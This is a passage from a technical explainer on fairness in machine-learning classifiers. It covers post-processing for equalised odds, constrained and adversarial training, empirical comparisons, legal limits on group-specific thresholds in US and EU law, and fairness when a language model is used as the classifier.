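If the organisation has only the classifier's yes-or-no decisions, it can do just two things within a group. It can reverse a randomly chosen share *a* of the positive decisions, and a randomly chosen share *b* of the negative ones. The group's rates then become

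new FPR = (1 − *a*) · FPR + *b* · (1 − FPR)

new TPR = (1 − *a*) · TPR + *b* · (1 − TPR).

Setting *a* and *b* to 0 or 1 gives four extreme cases:

| What happens to the decisions | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All stay the same | FPR 10%, TPR 80% | FPR 20%, TPR 70% |
| All become negative | FPR 0%, TPR 0% | FPR 0%, TPR 0% |
| All become positive | FPR 100%, TPR 100% | FPR 100%, TPR 100% |
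| All are reversed | FPR 90%, TPR 20% | FPR 80%, TPR 30% |

These are the corners of a four-sided region on the graph, and choosing *a* and *b* between 0 and 1 can give any point inside it. The two groups can share a point only where their regions overlap. Here, A's region contains all of B's, so the overlap is B's region.

The last step is to choose the point in the overlap with the lowest total loss, given the losses assigned to a false positive and a false negative. Both the error rates and the total loss are linear in the shares of decisions reversed, so this is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly. At least one corner of the overlap always has the lowest loss. If half of all people have a positive outcome and the two errors carry the same loss, the best corner is B's original point, where 25% of decisions are wrong. Calling everyone positive, or everyone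 negative, would make 50% wrong. But if a false positive carried more than 3.5 times the loss of a false negative, calling everyone negative would satisfy equalised odds with the lowest loss.

To move group A to B's point, the organisation solves

0.1 · (1 − *a*) + 0.9 · *b* = 0.2

0.8 · (1 − *a*) + 0.2 · *b* = 0.7,

which gives *a* ≈ 16% and *b* ≈ 13%. If group A has 1,000 people, half with a positive outcome, the expected results are:

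| Group A | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 400 | 350 |
| False negatives | 100 | 150 |
| False positives | 50 | 100 |
| True negatives | 450 | 400 |

The method reverses about 141 decisions in group A, about 121 of which were correct. This is levelling down, because group A ends up with 100 more mistakes and group B gains nothing.

The organisation has more options under equal opportunity. It could lower A's TPR to 70% by reversing an eighth of A's positive decisions, or raise B's TPR to 80% by reversing a third of B's negative decisions, which would also raise B's FPR from 20% to 47%. If the groups are the same size and half of each has a positive outcome, raising B's TPR does less harm than lowering A's when a false negative is more than about 1.4 times as harmful as a false positive.

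### Why equalised odds usually needs randomness

An organisation has more control with a score than with a yes-or-no decision because it can move the threshold. Each threshold produces one FPR and one TPR for a group. Plotting them for every threshold gives the group's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which runs from the bottom left of the graph, where nobody is classified as positive, to the top right, where everybody is. The better the score separates people with different outcomes, the closer the curve comes to the top left.

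Equal opportunity needs only one threshold per group. A horizontal line at a TPR of 75%, for example, crosses each group's ROC curve at the point that gives that group's threshold. The organisation only has to choose the TPR that minimises its expected loss from errors. This assumes that the curves have no gaps. A tool with few possible scores, such as COMPAS, which has ten, may have no threshold that gives exactly the chosen TPR.

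Equalised odds requires the groups to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, so fixed thresholds work only where the groups' ROC curves meet. Often the curves meet only at the two ends, where everyone gets the same decision, or at a point with a poor balance of errors. The group with the higher curve then needs a pair of rates below its curve, which no single threshold can produce.

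Choosing at random between two thresholds can give group A the same error rates as group B. Suppose a strict threshold gives group A an FPR of 2% and a TPR of 50%, while a lenient one gives 38% and 90%. Tossing a fair coin for each person to choose the threshold gives averages of 20% and 70%, which match group B's rates. The coin affects only people who score between the two thresholds, since those above the strict one are always classified as positive and those below the lenient one as negative. Reversing yes-or-no decisions at random would instead put everyone in group A at risk of a reversal.

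With several groups, the points that all of them can reach are those under every group's ROC curve. The highest TPR they can share at any FPR is therefore that of the group whose curve is lowest there, and better predictions for the other groups don't raise it. If the curves coincide, randomness is unnecessary, even if the groups need different thresholds to reach the same point. The curves coincide but the thresholds differ in the two lending examples that Hardt and colleagues use to show the limits of their criterion, because the groups' scores differ only by a fixed shift.

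### The credit-score study

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, which they treat as FICO scores, the kind many US lenders use. The scores ranged from 300 to 850, and the people scored were grouped as Asian, white non-Hispanic, Hispanic or Black. The positive outcome was avoiding default, which meant not falling 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months. The imaginary lender breaks even on borrowers with an 82% chance of avoiding default. Across the whole data set, that chance corresponds to a score of about 620, a common cut-off for loans at the best rates.

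| Rule | How the lender sets thresholds | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | For each group, the score at which 82% avoid default | 100% |
| One threshold | The same score for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | The same TPR in every group | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | Two thresholds per group, with random decisions between them | 80.2% |
| Statistical parity | The same share approved in every group | 69.8% |

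Ignoring race cost the lender almost nothing, but under the single threshold, Black applicants who would have repaid were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. Equal opportunity removed that gap at less than a quarter of the cost of statistical parity. Equalised odds cost more than twice as much as equal opportunity and made the lender more cautious, so in every group, people who would have repaid found it slightly harder to get a loan.

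These percentages are more useful for comparing the rules than for estimating a real bank's losses. Hardt and colleagues counted default on any account partly because the higher default rate made the contrast between equal opportunity and equalised odds easier to see. At a score of 620, the chance of default on a new loan was only about 2%. They also calculated profits from the same data they used to set the thresholds, so the study doesn't show how well the rules would work on new applicants.

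### When the method is optimal, and when it fails

Hardt and colleagues proved that adjusting decisions after training can be just as good as training a fair model if the score is each person's true probability of a positive outcome, given all the features and the group. In that case, no classifier that satisfies equalised odds has a lower expected loss than the best one derived from the score and the group.

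The proof takes any classifier that satisfies equalised odds and replaces it with one that uses only the score and the group. For each new person, the replacement picks someone at random with the same score and group and applies the original classifier to that other person's features. Among people with the same true probability, the remaining features carry no information about the outcome, so the swap leaves each group's error rates unchanged.

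Hardt and colleagues also bound the extra loss from using an imperfect score. Suppose that, among people in the same group with the same outcome, the share above any threshold differs by at most *d* between the real score and the ideal one. If each error carries a loss of at most 1, the average loss is at most 2√2 · *d* above the optimum. With a *d* of 5 percentage points, the bound is 0.14, equivalent to 14 extra mistakes per 100 people, so the guarantee is reassuring only for very good scores.

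A simplified model can fall far short. In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) construct a case in which half of all people have a positive outcome. The two possible inputs, the group and one other feature, are both good predictors. For example, the group might match the outcome for 95% of people, and the other feature might match it for 90%.

If the model may use only one input, it uses group membership. Everyone in a group then gets the same score, so post-processing cannot tell them apart. The only adjusted rules that satisfy equalised odds ignore the data completely and are wrong half the time. A model that used the other feature would be wrong only 10% of the time and would satisfy equalised odds without adjustment, because that feature is equally reliable in both groups.

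A model with access to both inputs can fail in the same way if it outputs only the most likely class. Whenever the inputs disagree, the group is the better guide, so the classification always matches the group. A true probability score keeps the information that this classification discards:

| | Feature suggests positive | Feature suggests negative |
|---|---|---|
| Group with mostly positive outcomes | 99.4% | 68% |
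| Group with mostly negative outcomes | 32% | 0.6% |

Thresholds of 80% for the first row and 20% for the second classify everyone by the feature, and so recover the accurate classifier that satisfies equalised odds.

Group membership rarely predicts an outcome this well, so the loss will usually be smaller. But post-processing cannot restore information the model has discarded. Woodworth and colleagues therefore recommend applying the criterion during training too, then using fresh data to correct the remaining gap.

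### How it performed in eight evaluations

Narla's eight evaluations used ThresholdOptimizer, a tool from the open-source package Fairlearn that sets random or fixed thresholds for each group. In each evaluation, Narla adjusted up to three models, which were a logistic regression, a random forest and a gradient boosting model. The last two combine many decision trees. The table shows the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps, in percentage points, before and after adjusting for equalised odds. Bold marks the cases where the gap grew.

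| Data | Groups | Logistic regression | Random forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 70.1 → 65.4 | **68.6 → 73.1** | 100 → 65.9 |
| Income | Race | 72.8 → 31.4 | **73.2 → 83.6** | 76.7 → 41.7 |
| Law school, race as an input | Race | 54.3 → 6.0 | not tested | 52.8 → 0.7 |
| Law school, race left out | Race | 54.3 → 6.1 | 52.4 → 47.2 | 51.8 → 1.6 |
| Consumer loans | Income band | **3.8 → 4.7** | not tested | 5.3 → 4.9 |
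| Farm loans | Business type | **0.5 → 4.7** | not tested | **7.3 → 17.7** |
| Health care | Race | 3.4 → 3.0 | **5.3 → 7.1** | 5.6 → 3.9 |
| School maths | Sex | 20.4 → 18.8 | 26.3 → 18.0 | 31.4 → 11.4 |

The gap shrank in 15 of the 21 cases. It shrank in 12 of the 14 that began with a gap above 20 points, but in only 3 of the 7 that began below 8 points. After the adjustment, 11 cases still had a gap of more than 10 points. The pattern was similar when Narla adjusted the models for statistical parity, and the gap grew in three of the four cases that began below 5 points. Both law school rows use the same 18,692 records, so the evidence comes from seven independent sources.

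Very small groups distort the first two rows. The COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and one person's result can move a group's rate from 0% to 100%. Without these two groups, the initial gap for gradient boosting was 30 points instead of 100.

Another problem was that the tool set its thresholds on the models' training data. A random forest can fit its training data almost perfectly, so thresholds based on the few errors it makes there work badly on new people. Three of the six failures in the table were random forests. When Narla set the thresholds on separate data and adjusted for statistical parity, the random forest's gap in the school data fell from 24 points to 1 instead of rising to 36. Narla didn't repeat this check for equalised odds, but the same explanation probably applies.

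If the original gap is small, sampling error in the new thresholds can easily outweigh the benefit. The evidence for this harm is limited, however, because three of the four failures where the original gap was below 8 points came from the two sets of loan data, whose groups are income bands and types of business, not demographic groups.

A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. The original models used a default threshold, while the tool set thresholds to maximise the average of the TPR and the true negative rate. In the consumer loan data, the adjustment for statistical parity brought the income bands almost level under gradient boosting. But the share of borrowers predicted to default rose from under 4% to about 40% in every band, although only 20% defaulted. Narla didn't test the new objective without a fairness constraint, so the study can't separate the effect of the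 objective from that of the constraint.

*Where to Intervene?* (2026) tested post-processing on models trained on synthetic records, which a program generates from real ones, adding noise to protect privacy. Equalised-odds post-processing remained stable as the level of privacy changed. Reject option classification, which changes decisions only for people near the threshold, was the most consistent method, and the calibrated method of Pleiss and colleagues was the most erratic. Adjusting decisions after training reduced group gaps more than the interventions it tested at earlier stages.

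### Why the rule needs each person's group

Group-specific thresholds work only if the organisation knows the group of everyone it classifies, not just of the people in its test data. In some cases, no useful rule can satisfy equalised odds without that information. *Beyond Blackwell* (van Rooyen, 2026) considers a signal that is perfect in one group and noisy in the other. Suppose such a signal is always right in group 1 and wrong for 20% of people in group 2. A rule that doesn't use group membership gives a positive decision with probability *u* after a positive signal and *v* after a negative one. The TPR is *u* in group 1 and 0.8*u* + 0.2*v* in group 2. These are equal only if *u* = *v*, which means the signal has no effect on the decision. A rule that uses group membership can add errors to group 1's signal until it matches group 2's.

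Organisations sometimes have only group records with random errors added to protect people's privacy. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) adapts the method of Hardt and colleagues to these records. If the original classifier doesn't use the altered records, the organisation can estimate the classifier's error rates in the true groups. A modified linear program then equalises those rates, even though the final decision rule uses the altered records instead of people's true groups.

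*CAFP* (2026) doesn't need group labels at decision time. It runs the trained model twice for each person, once with each value of the protected attribute, and averages the two predictions. This removes the model's direct use of the attribute, but it doesn't ensure equal error rates. The average doesn't depend on the group label, so it can't satisfy equalised odds in van Rooyen's example unless it ignores the signal.

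### Objections to random decisions

Randomisation can lead to different decisions for two people in the same group with the same score, and nothing in their records will explain the difference. Someone rejected at random may also apply again and be accepted, unless the organisation keeps the first result.

A lottery can be a fair way to choose between people with equal claims, but the people between the two thresholds have different scores, and those scores still help predict who will have the positive outcome. Randomising their decisions discards some of that information to make the predictions for their group no better than those for another group, as equalised odds requires. Someone who gets the wrong decision as a result has a stronger complaint than someone who loses a lottery between people with equal claims.

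Randomness also complicates auditing. Narla found that identical runs of the experiment gave different results because the software drew new random numbers each time. Fixing the starting point of the random number generator made the results repeatable, but it did not give the people affected a better reason for the decisions made about them.

An organisation can make fewer random decisions by allowing some difference between the groups' error rates. In the example of groups A and B, allowing a difference of 5 points in each rate halves the number of reversals. The organisation can also choose equal opportunity, which usually needs no randomness. If it insists on exact equalised odds, it may have to use randomness, because Woodworth and colleagues note that in many cases the only non-random classifiers that satisfy the criterion give everyone the same decision.

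### Group-specific thresholds in American law

American law forbids many of these adjustments when the groups are races or sexes. The U.S. Code's *§ 2000e–2. Unlawful employment practices* (1995) bans employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-off scores on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress added the ban in 1991 to stop "race norming", which meant scoring job seekers relative to others of their own race. If a hiring classifier counts as such a test, separate thresholds for Black and white applicants are illegal even if they equalise error rates.

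The same law also makes employers liable for "disparate impact", where a practice disadvantages a group without an adequate business reason, whatever the employer intended. An employer may therefore have to replace a test because of its unequal effects, but can't fix the test by giving each race its own cut-off.

*§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, from the federal consumer finance regulator (CFPB), similarly prohibits lenders from considering race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction. Of the five rules in the credit-score study, only the single threshold complies. Age is an exception, since lenders may favour applicants aged 62 or over.

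In April 2026, the CFPB also stopped using disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). The rule took effect in July and restricts special purpose credit programmes, which lenders can use to reach disadvantaged groups. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for these programmes, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B* (2026) explains.

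Fair housing and advocacy groups sued on 27 May, according to National Law Review's *Fair Housing Groups Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Rollback* (2026). They didn't ask the court to suspend the rule while it considers the case, and Consumer Finance Monitor reports that written arguments are scheduled to run into December 2026. Disparate-impact liability survives under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*, so lenders still have a legal reason to measure unequal effects.

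Bail has no equivalent of these employment and credit rules, but constitutional law may lead to the same result. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) says that an algorithm favouring a disadvantaged group in bail decisions would probably be illegal in the United States, given the recent rulings against affirmative action in university admissions, but might be easier to justify in the EU.

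### Group-specific thresholds in EU law

EU law distinguishes direct discrimination, which treats someone worse because of a protected characteristic, from indirect discrimination, which puts a group at a disadvantage through an apparently neutral rule. *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025) explains that direct discrimination has no legal justification outside a few narrow, explicit exceptions. Direct discrimination also requires no intent, according to *It's complicated* (2025), so good motives don't help much. A bank that refuses an applicant who would have qualified under another ethnic group's threshold therefore risks discriminating directly.

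The main possible defence is positive action, which means measures that help disadvantaged groups. EU law permits such measures within limits. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024) notes that fairness methods, including Hardt and colleagues' method, could count as positive action. This defence fits a lower lending threshold for a disadvantaged group better than it fits the reversals in group A, which harm one group without helping anyone.

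The new Article 4a of the AI Act permits the use of data about ethnicity but doesn't itself permit treating ethnic groups differently. It also requires the data to be deleted afterwards, which suits an audit or a single round of retraining better than group-specific thresholds, because those require every new applicant's group for as long as they are used.

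## Equalising error rates during training

A developer who can retrain the model can require equal error rates during training. The training data must then record each person's group, but the finished model can often apply the same rule to everyone without knowing their group. However, ordinary training methods can't work directly with a limit on an error rate.

### Why an error rate is hard to train on

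Training usually adjusts a model's numerical weights in small steps. At each step, the computer calculates the gradient, which is how fast the loss changes as each weight changes, and moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss.

An error rate doesn't show which way to change the weights. Suppose 100 people in a group have a negative outcome and 20 of them score above the threshold, which makes the FPR 20%. A tiny change in the weights shifts all their scores, but the FPR stays the same unless someone crosses the threshold, so the gradient is zero. If one person crosses, the FPR jumps to 19% or 21%.

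Developers who only want accuracy avoid this by replacing the number of errors with a smooth loss that grows as a score moves further to the wrong side of the threshold. In simple models such as logistic regression, this loss is also convex, or bowl-shaped, so training can't get stuck in a dip above the lowest point. A fairness constraint is harder to handle because it limits the difference between two error rates. Even if the developer replaces each rate with a convex function, the difference between the two functions usually isn't convex.

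### Replacing the error rate with a covariance

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, constrain a substitute for the error rate. Their method applies to classifiers with a decision boundary, which separates the people classified as positive from the rest. Each person gets a number *g*, which is 0 if the classification is correct and minus the person's distance from the boundary if it is wrong. With *z* equal to 0 or 1 depending on the group, and *z̄* as its average, the constraint on *N* people is

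−*c* ≤ (1/*N*) · Σ (*z* − *z̄*) · *g* ≤ *c*.

The middle expression is the covariance between group and error, which is zero when *g* has the same average in both groups. To constrain only the FPR, the developer sets *g* to 0 for everyone except the false positives. For linear models, the constraint is a difference of convex functions. Existing heuristics solve the resulting training problem quickly but may not find the best classifier.

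A covariance of zero doesn't guarantee equal error rates either, because one false positive far from the boundary can count as much as ten close to it. Base rates also matter, because the formula averages *g* over the whole group, including people who can't be false positives. In the COMPAS data that Zafar and colleagues used, 48% of Black defendants and 61% of white defendants had no new arrest. If false positives were equally far from the boundary in both groups, a covariance of zero would leave the FPR about 1.3 times as high for Black defendants.

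Logistic regressions with race as an input were trained on half of the 5,278 defendants and tested on the rest. The table shows the results of constraining both error rates. Each gap is the rate for Black defendants minus the rate for white defendants, in percentage points.

| Method | Accuracy | FPR gap | FNR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 66.8% | 18 | −30 |
| Covariance constraint | 66.1% | 3 | −11 |
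| Retraining with larger penalties for one group's errors | 66.0% | 1 | −9 |
| Post-processing | 64.5% | −1 | −1 |

Zafar and colleagues blame the small training set for the gaps their method left. The base-rate problem may have contributed, since it would push both gaps in the directions they found. The table can't show which method is best, because post-processing was less accurate but came closer to equal error rates.

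Equalising one error rate across groups can make the other less equal. In a synthetic data set where one group had higher rates of both errors, constraining only the false negative rate cut the gap in that rate between the groups from 14 percentage points to 4, but widened the gap in the false positive rate from 25 points to 55. Constraining both rates reduced accuracy from 80% to 69%.

### Turning the constraint into a game

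Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, keep the true error rates and put a price on violating the constraints. For equalised odds, each group's TPR and FPR must be within a tolerance ε of the rate for everyone. With two groups, that makes eight limits, an upper and a lower one for each rate in each group. Let *vₖ* be the difference that limit *k* restricts, and λₖ the price of exceeding that limit. The Lagrangian, which combines the error with the priced violations, is

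*L*(*Q*, λ) = err(*Q*) + Σₖ λₖ · (*vₖ*(*Q*) − ε).

Here *Q* is a mixture of classifiers, one of which the system picks at random for each decision. One player chooses *Q* to make *L* as small as possible, and the other chooses prices to make it as large as possible, with a cap *M* on their total. Using mixtures removes the obstacle of non-convexity, because a mixture's error rates are weighted averages of its members' rates. Each round has three steps:

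1. Set the prices to λₖ = *M* · exp(θₖ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(θⱼ)), where every θ starts at 0.
2. Train the classifier *h* that minimises *L* at these prices.
3. Add η · (*vₖ*(*h*) − ε) to each θₖ, where η sets the size of the step. This raises the prices of violated limits relative to the others.

The second step is ordinary training with a different weight for each person. For someone in group *a* with outcome *y*, the cost of a positive classification changes by

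λ(*a*,*y*)/*p*(*a*,*y*) − Σ λ(*a*′,*y*)/*p*(*y*).

Here λ(*a*,*y*) is the Lagrange multiplier for the upper limit minus the one for the lower limit, and the sum runs over all groups *a*′. The share of all people who are in group *a* and have outcome *y* is *p*(*a*,*y*), and the share with outcome *y* is *p*(*y*).

In the post-processing example, groups A and B have FPRs of 10% and 20%, and TPRs of 80% and 70%. Each group has 1,000 people, half with a positive outcome. Let ε be 1 percentage point, *M* be 1 and η be 10. In the first round, the multipliers on the upper and lower limits cancel out, so training produces the original classifier. Each group's rates are 5 points from the overall rates, so they exceed four of the limits by 4 points and are within the other four by 6 points.

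The values of θ become 0.4 and −0.6, and the multipliers become 0.163 and 0.060. Their difference of 0.103, divided by a share of 0.25, changes the error weights by 0.41. In the second round, an error about someone in B therefore has a weight of 1.41, and an error about someone in A has a weight of 0.59. If the next classifier favours B too much, the multipliers move back. If the change in the weights exceeds 1, the algorithm trains on some people's outcomes as if they were reversed.

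The final classifier is the average of the classifiers from all the rounds, so it involves random decisions, like exact equalised odds in post-processing. A developer who wants a single classifier can try a grid of penalty weights and pick the best result, but for equalised odds the grid has two dimensions with two groups and six with four groups, which Agarwal and colleagues consider impractical.

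If neither player could gain more than ν by changing their choice, the training error is at most 2ν above the lowest possible for a mixture that meets the limits, and no limit is exceeded by more than (1 + 2ν)/*M*. With *M* at 1, as in the example, the second bound guarantees nothing, while an *M* of 100 and a small ν keep the excess to at most about 1 percentage point. Both bounds assume that each round finds the classifier with the lowest weighted error. Logistic regression minimises a smooth substitute for that error, so the guarantee is only approximate when it is used.

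The gap can be larger on new data than on the training data. For most types of model, the possible increase shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of training examples from a given group with a given outcome. As when measuring a gap, more data from a large group doesn't help a small one. The possible increase is also larger for more flexible models.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on income, COMPAS, law school and Dutch census data. It matched or beat post-processing, which removed nearly all of the gap but sometimes made more errors. The method can't enforce predictive parity or calibration, because the classifier's predictions determine who is counted in their denominators, but it works with many kinds of model. According to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), the version in the Fairlearn package needs only a learner that can be fitted to data and make predictions.

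### Training against a second model

A neural network can be trained against an adversary, a second model that predicts each person's group from the first model's output. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, adapt this method to equalised odds by also giving the adversary the true outcome. If base rates differ between groups, the outcome alone gives some information about the group. The first model's scores add to that information only if they differ by group among people with the same outcome, which equalised odds for scores forbids. For equal opportunity, the adversary is trained only on people with a positive outcome.

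Let *g* now be the gradient of the predictor's loss and *h* the gradient of the adversary's loss, both with respect to the predictor's weights. The predictor moves its weights against the direction

*g* − proj(*g* onto *h*) − α*h*.

The middle term removes the part of the step that would affect the adversary, and the last term, weighted by α, makes the adversary's guesses worse.

If the best possible adversary gains nothing from seeing the score, the predictor satisfies equalised odds. Zhang and colleagues prove that training reaches this point if both models converge and the adversary's loss has a suitable shape, but they acknowledge that neural networks usually don't meet these conditions. A weak adversary may also miss a real difference.

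They tested the method on income data with a logistic regression as the predictor:

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| FNR | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The false negative rate (FNR) gap narrowed almost entirely because the model missed 222 more high-earning men. It found only 2 more high-earning women. Neither remaining gap is statistically significant, but the test set had only 590 high-earning women, so the true FNR gap could plausibly be as large as 5 percentage points.

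Zhang and colleagues say this kind of training is hard to get right. Their first models often came closer to statistical parity than to equalised odds, and they had to increase α gradually while reducing the step size.

*MIFair* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) calculates a penalty directly instead of training an adversary. The penalty is the mutual information between group and prediction among people with the same outcome, which is zero when the prediction reveals nothing about the group beyond what the outcome already does. It is estimated from the small batches of examples that the neural network processes at each training step. A batch of 256 people contains on average fewer than three members of a group that makes up 1% of the data, so small groups require large batches. The framework covers equalised odds, but the experiments test only equal opportunity, accuracy parity and statistical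 parity.

Adversaries are still used with newer kinds of model. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) work with models that are trained on many tables and then use labelled examples to make predictions about a new table, without retraining. During training, a randomly chosen column stands in for the demographic group, and an adversary is trained to predict it. On 132 tasks, this improved fairness measures by 32% to 75% over the strongest comparable model, but reduced accuracy by 2% to 11%. The adversary isn't given the outcome, so if the method fully succeeded it would produce statistical parity, which a useful classifier can't combine with equalised odds when base rates differ.

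### Comparing methods at the same tolerance

Many papers report that training with a constraint beats post-processing, but these comparisons can be misleading. Post-processing usually aims for exactly equal error rates, while constrained training leaves a gap between groups and keeps some accuracy in return, as in the COMPAS results above. The methods may also start from different models, so one may do better only because its model produced better scores.

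Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, correct for both problems. They extend post-processing to allow any chosen tolerance, the largest difference in TPR or FPR allowed between two groups. They also "unprocess" each constrained model by choosing the group thresholds that maximise its accuracy, with no fairness constraint. This shows how good the model's underlying scores are.

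Suppose an unconstrained model is 83% accurate with a gap of 20 points, and a constrained one is 80% accurate with a gap of 5. Neither is better on both measures. If unprocessing raises the constrained model's accuracy only to 82%, the unconstrained model has the better scores. A fair comparison would then adjust the unconstrained model's thresholds until its gap is also 5 points and check whether its accuracy is still above 80%.

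The main experiment used five prediction tasks from American census surveys, with 0.6 to 2.3 million records each and four racial groups. For each task, Cruz and Hardt trained 1,000 models with 20 methods, including the game-based method and two that change the data before training. They chose the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing and used separate data to adjust its thresholds for each of a series of tolerances, one percentage point apart. They then compared the results with all 1,000 models on a test set.

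After adjustment, that single model matched or beat every other model at every tolerance, within the margin of error. The result also held with only two racial groups and on medical survey data, across 11,000 models in total. The game-based method was among the best of the alternatives but took about ten times as long to train as ordinary gradient boosting.

Fairness methods can still be useful during training. In three of the five tasks, the model with the best scores came from gradient boosting combined with a fairness method, perhaps because those methods used more computing power. But they helped by improving prediction, and threshold adjustment then gave the best available trade-off between prediction and equality.

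The finding fits the theorem of Hardt and colleagues that post-processing is nearly optimal when the scores are nearly optimal. Gradient boosting probably produces nearly optimal scores on large tables of data. The experiment didn't cover images or text. Its large samples also made the thresholds reliable, which they weren't for some of the small groups in Narla's evaluations.

Later work mostly supports post-processing but also includes a clear exception:

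- In the synthetic-data tests of *Where to Intervene?*, post-processing also gave the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy.
- *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) constrains a model during training until its gap falls below a set level, then adjusts its output. For equalised odds on two data sets, the combination usually performed between the two methods used alone. This weakens the practical case for doing both, as Woodworth and colleagues recommended.
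- *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) reports a training penalty that was 83.3% accurate on income data with a gap of 2.3 points between women and men, compared with 80.3% and 2.1 points for post-processing.

The last comparison is between methods with nearly the same gap, so it avoids the first of the two problems. But it covers only the final results on one data set, and differences in the underlying scores may explain part of the 3-point advantage.

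### When the classifier is a language model

An organisation can also describe a person to a large language model and ask it to predict whether they will repay a loan or reoffend. If the model's weights are public, the organisation can retrain it with any of these methods, though at considerable cost. The organisation can usually access only the output of a commercial model such as GPT or Claude.

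An organisation can ask for fairness in the prompt, for example by telling the model to assign labels equally across groups. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (Xian, Wan and Zhao, 2025) describes the results of earlier attempts as inconsistent, partly because small changes in wording affect the answers. If a prompt fails, the organisation can only guess what to try next.

Xian and colleagues instead use the language model's predictions as inputs to a small classifier. They prompt it with multiple-choice questions about the person's outcome and about their likely group given each outcome, then record the probability it assigns to each answer. They correct these probabilities using labelled examples, then apply a fairness method to them, such as the game-based method or post-processing. The language model stays unchanged, and the final classifier doesn't need the person's recorded group.

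They tested this on five data sets with GPT-4o and three open models, all now old. The fairness methods generally achieved better trade-offs than mixing the ordinary classifier with one that always gives the most common answer. With fewer than 1,000 training examples from the income data, the approach also beat classifiers trained on the original table or on the language model's internal representations. With more data, both alternatives performed better, because reducing each person to a few probabilities discarded useful information.

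Leaving out the questions about the group usually made the results worse, but not in the COMPAS data, where the models' answers identified defendants' race with a balanced accuracy (the average over the two groups) of only 66%. An organisation that knows each person's group and may use it doesn't need the questions, because it can set a separate threshold for each group on the probability of the outcome alone. If the model returns only a final answer, Xian and colleagues suggest asking it several times or asking it to state a probability.

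Less is known about the size of the original gaps than about how to reduce them. *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* (2024) evaluates models on 1,000 people from the income data. A random sample of that size contains only about 36 high-earning women, so an estimate of their TPR could easily be off by 16 percentage points. *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML* (2023) compares men and women in the German credit data, but Cruz and Hardt avoided that dataset because its coding makes it impossible to recover people's sex accurately.

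Leaving out answers that don't fit the required format can also distort measured error rates. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) calculates accuracy only from answers that a program can parse. Suppose a model approves 70 of 100 good borrowers in each of two groups, but gives unusable answers for 20 of the other 30 in the second group. Excluding those 20 would raise the second group's measured TPR from 70% to 87.5%, even though no more of its members received loans.

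*FairLens* (2026) tests models that classify people from images. In health care, one of them gave adverse labels to Black people nine times as often as to Asian people, although the gap was only 0.8 percentage points. These are rates of adverse labels, not error rates, so they don't show which group the model misclassified more often.

### Adjusting or retraining

An organisation that sees only a model's scores or answers must adjust them or train a small classifier on them. One that can retrain the model should still begin by adjusting the most accurate model it has, using data held back from training, until the gap in error rates between groups is within the tolerance it wants. Training a model with a constraint on error rates is worth the extra work only if that model does better on new people at the same tolerance.

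That comparison matters less if the organisation doesn't know people's groups when it makes decisions, or isn't allowed to use them. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) keeps a single threshold for everyone because group-specific thresholds can violate laws against disparate treatment. Constrained and adversarial training can also produce one rule for everyone. However, deciding without group information lowered accuracy by about 5 points in the invented data of Zafar and colleagues, and in van Rooyen's example no useful rule can satisfy equalised odds without it.

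The choice between constraining a model during training and adjusting its predictions afterwards also depends on the model's capacity. A flexible model trained on plenty of data probably keeps most of the useful information in its scores, which favours adjustment. A very simple model may lose that information, as in the example by Woodworth and colleagues, and a constraint during training can then make the model rely on a better feature.

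## What equalising costs, who bears it and whether it lasts

A gap in error rates can close because a classifier makes fewer mistakes about the group it served worse, or because it makes more mistakes about everyone else. Either result passes a test of equal error rates. The cause of the gap largely determines which result is achievable.

### Where performance gaps come from

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide each group's error rate into noise, bias and variance. "Bias" here means a model's systematic error, not prejudice.

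| Part of the error | What it is | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Errors that even the best possible rule would make with the recorded features | Recording more informative features |
| Bias | Errors the model tends to make whatever training sample it gets, because it can't represent the best rule | A richer model |
| Variance | Errors that come from the accidents of one particular training sample | More training data |

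The parts add up to the group's error rate, so the gap between two groups is the sum of the differences in noise, bias and variance. (The variance term can be negative. If a model is usually wrong about someone, an unusual training sample may make it right.)

A learning curve, which plots a group's error rate against the number of training examples *n*, helps to separate these causes. Chen and colleagues fit the curve

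error = α · *n*^(−β) + δ.

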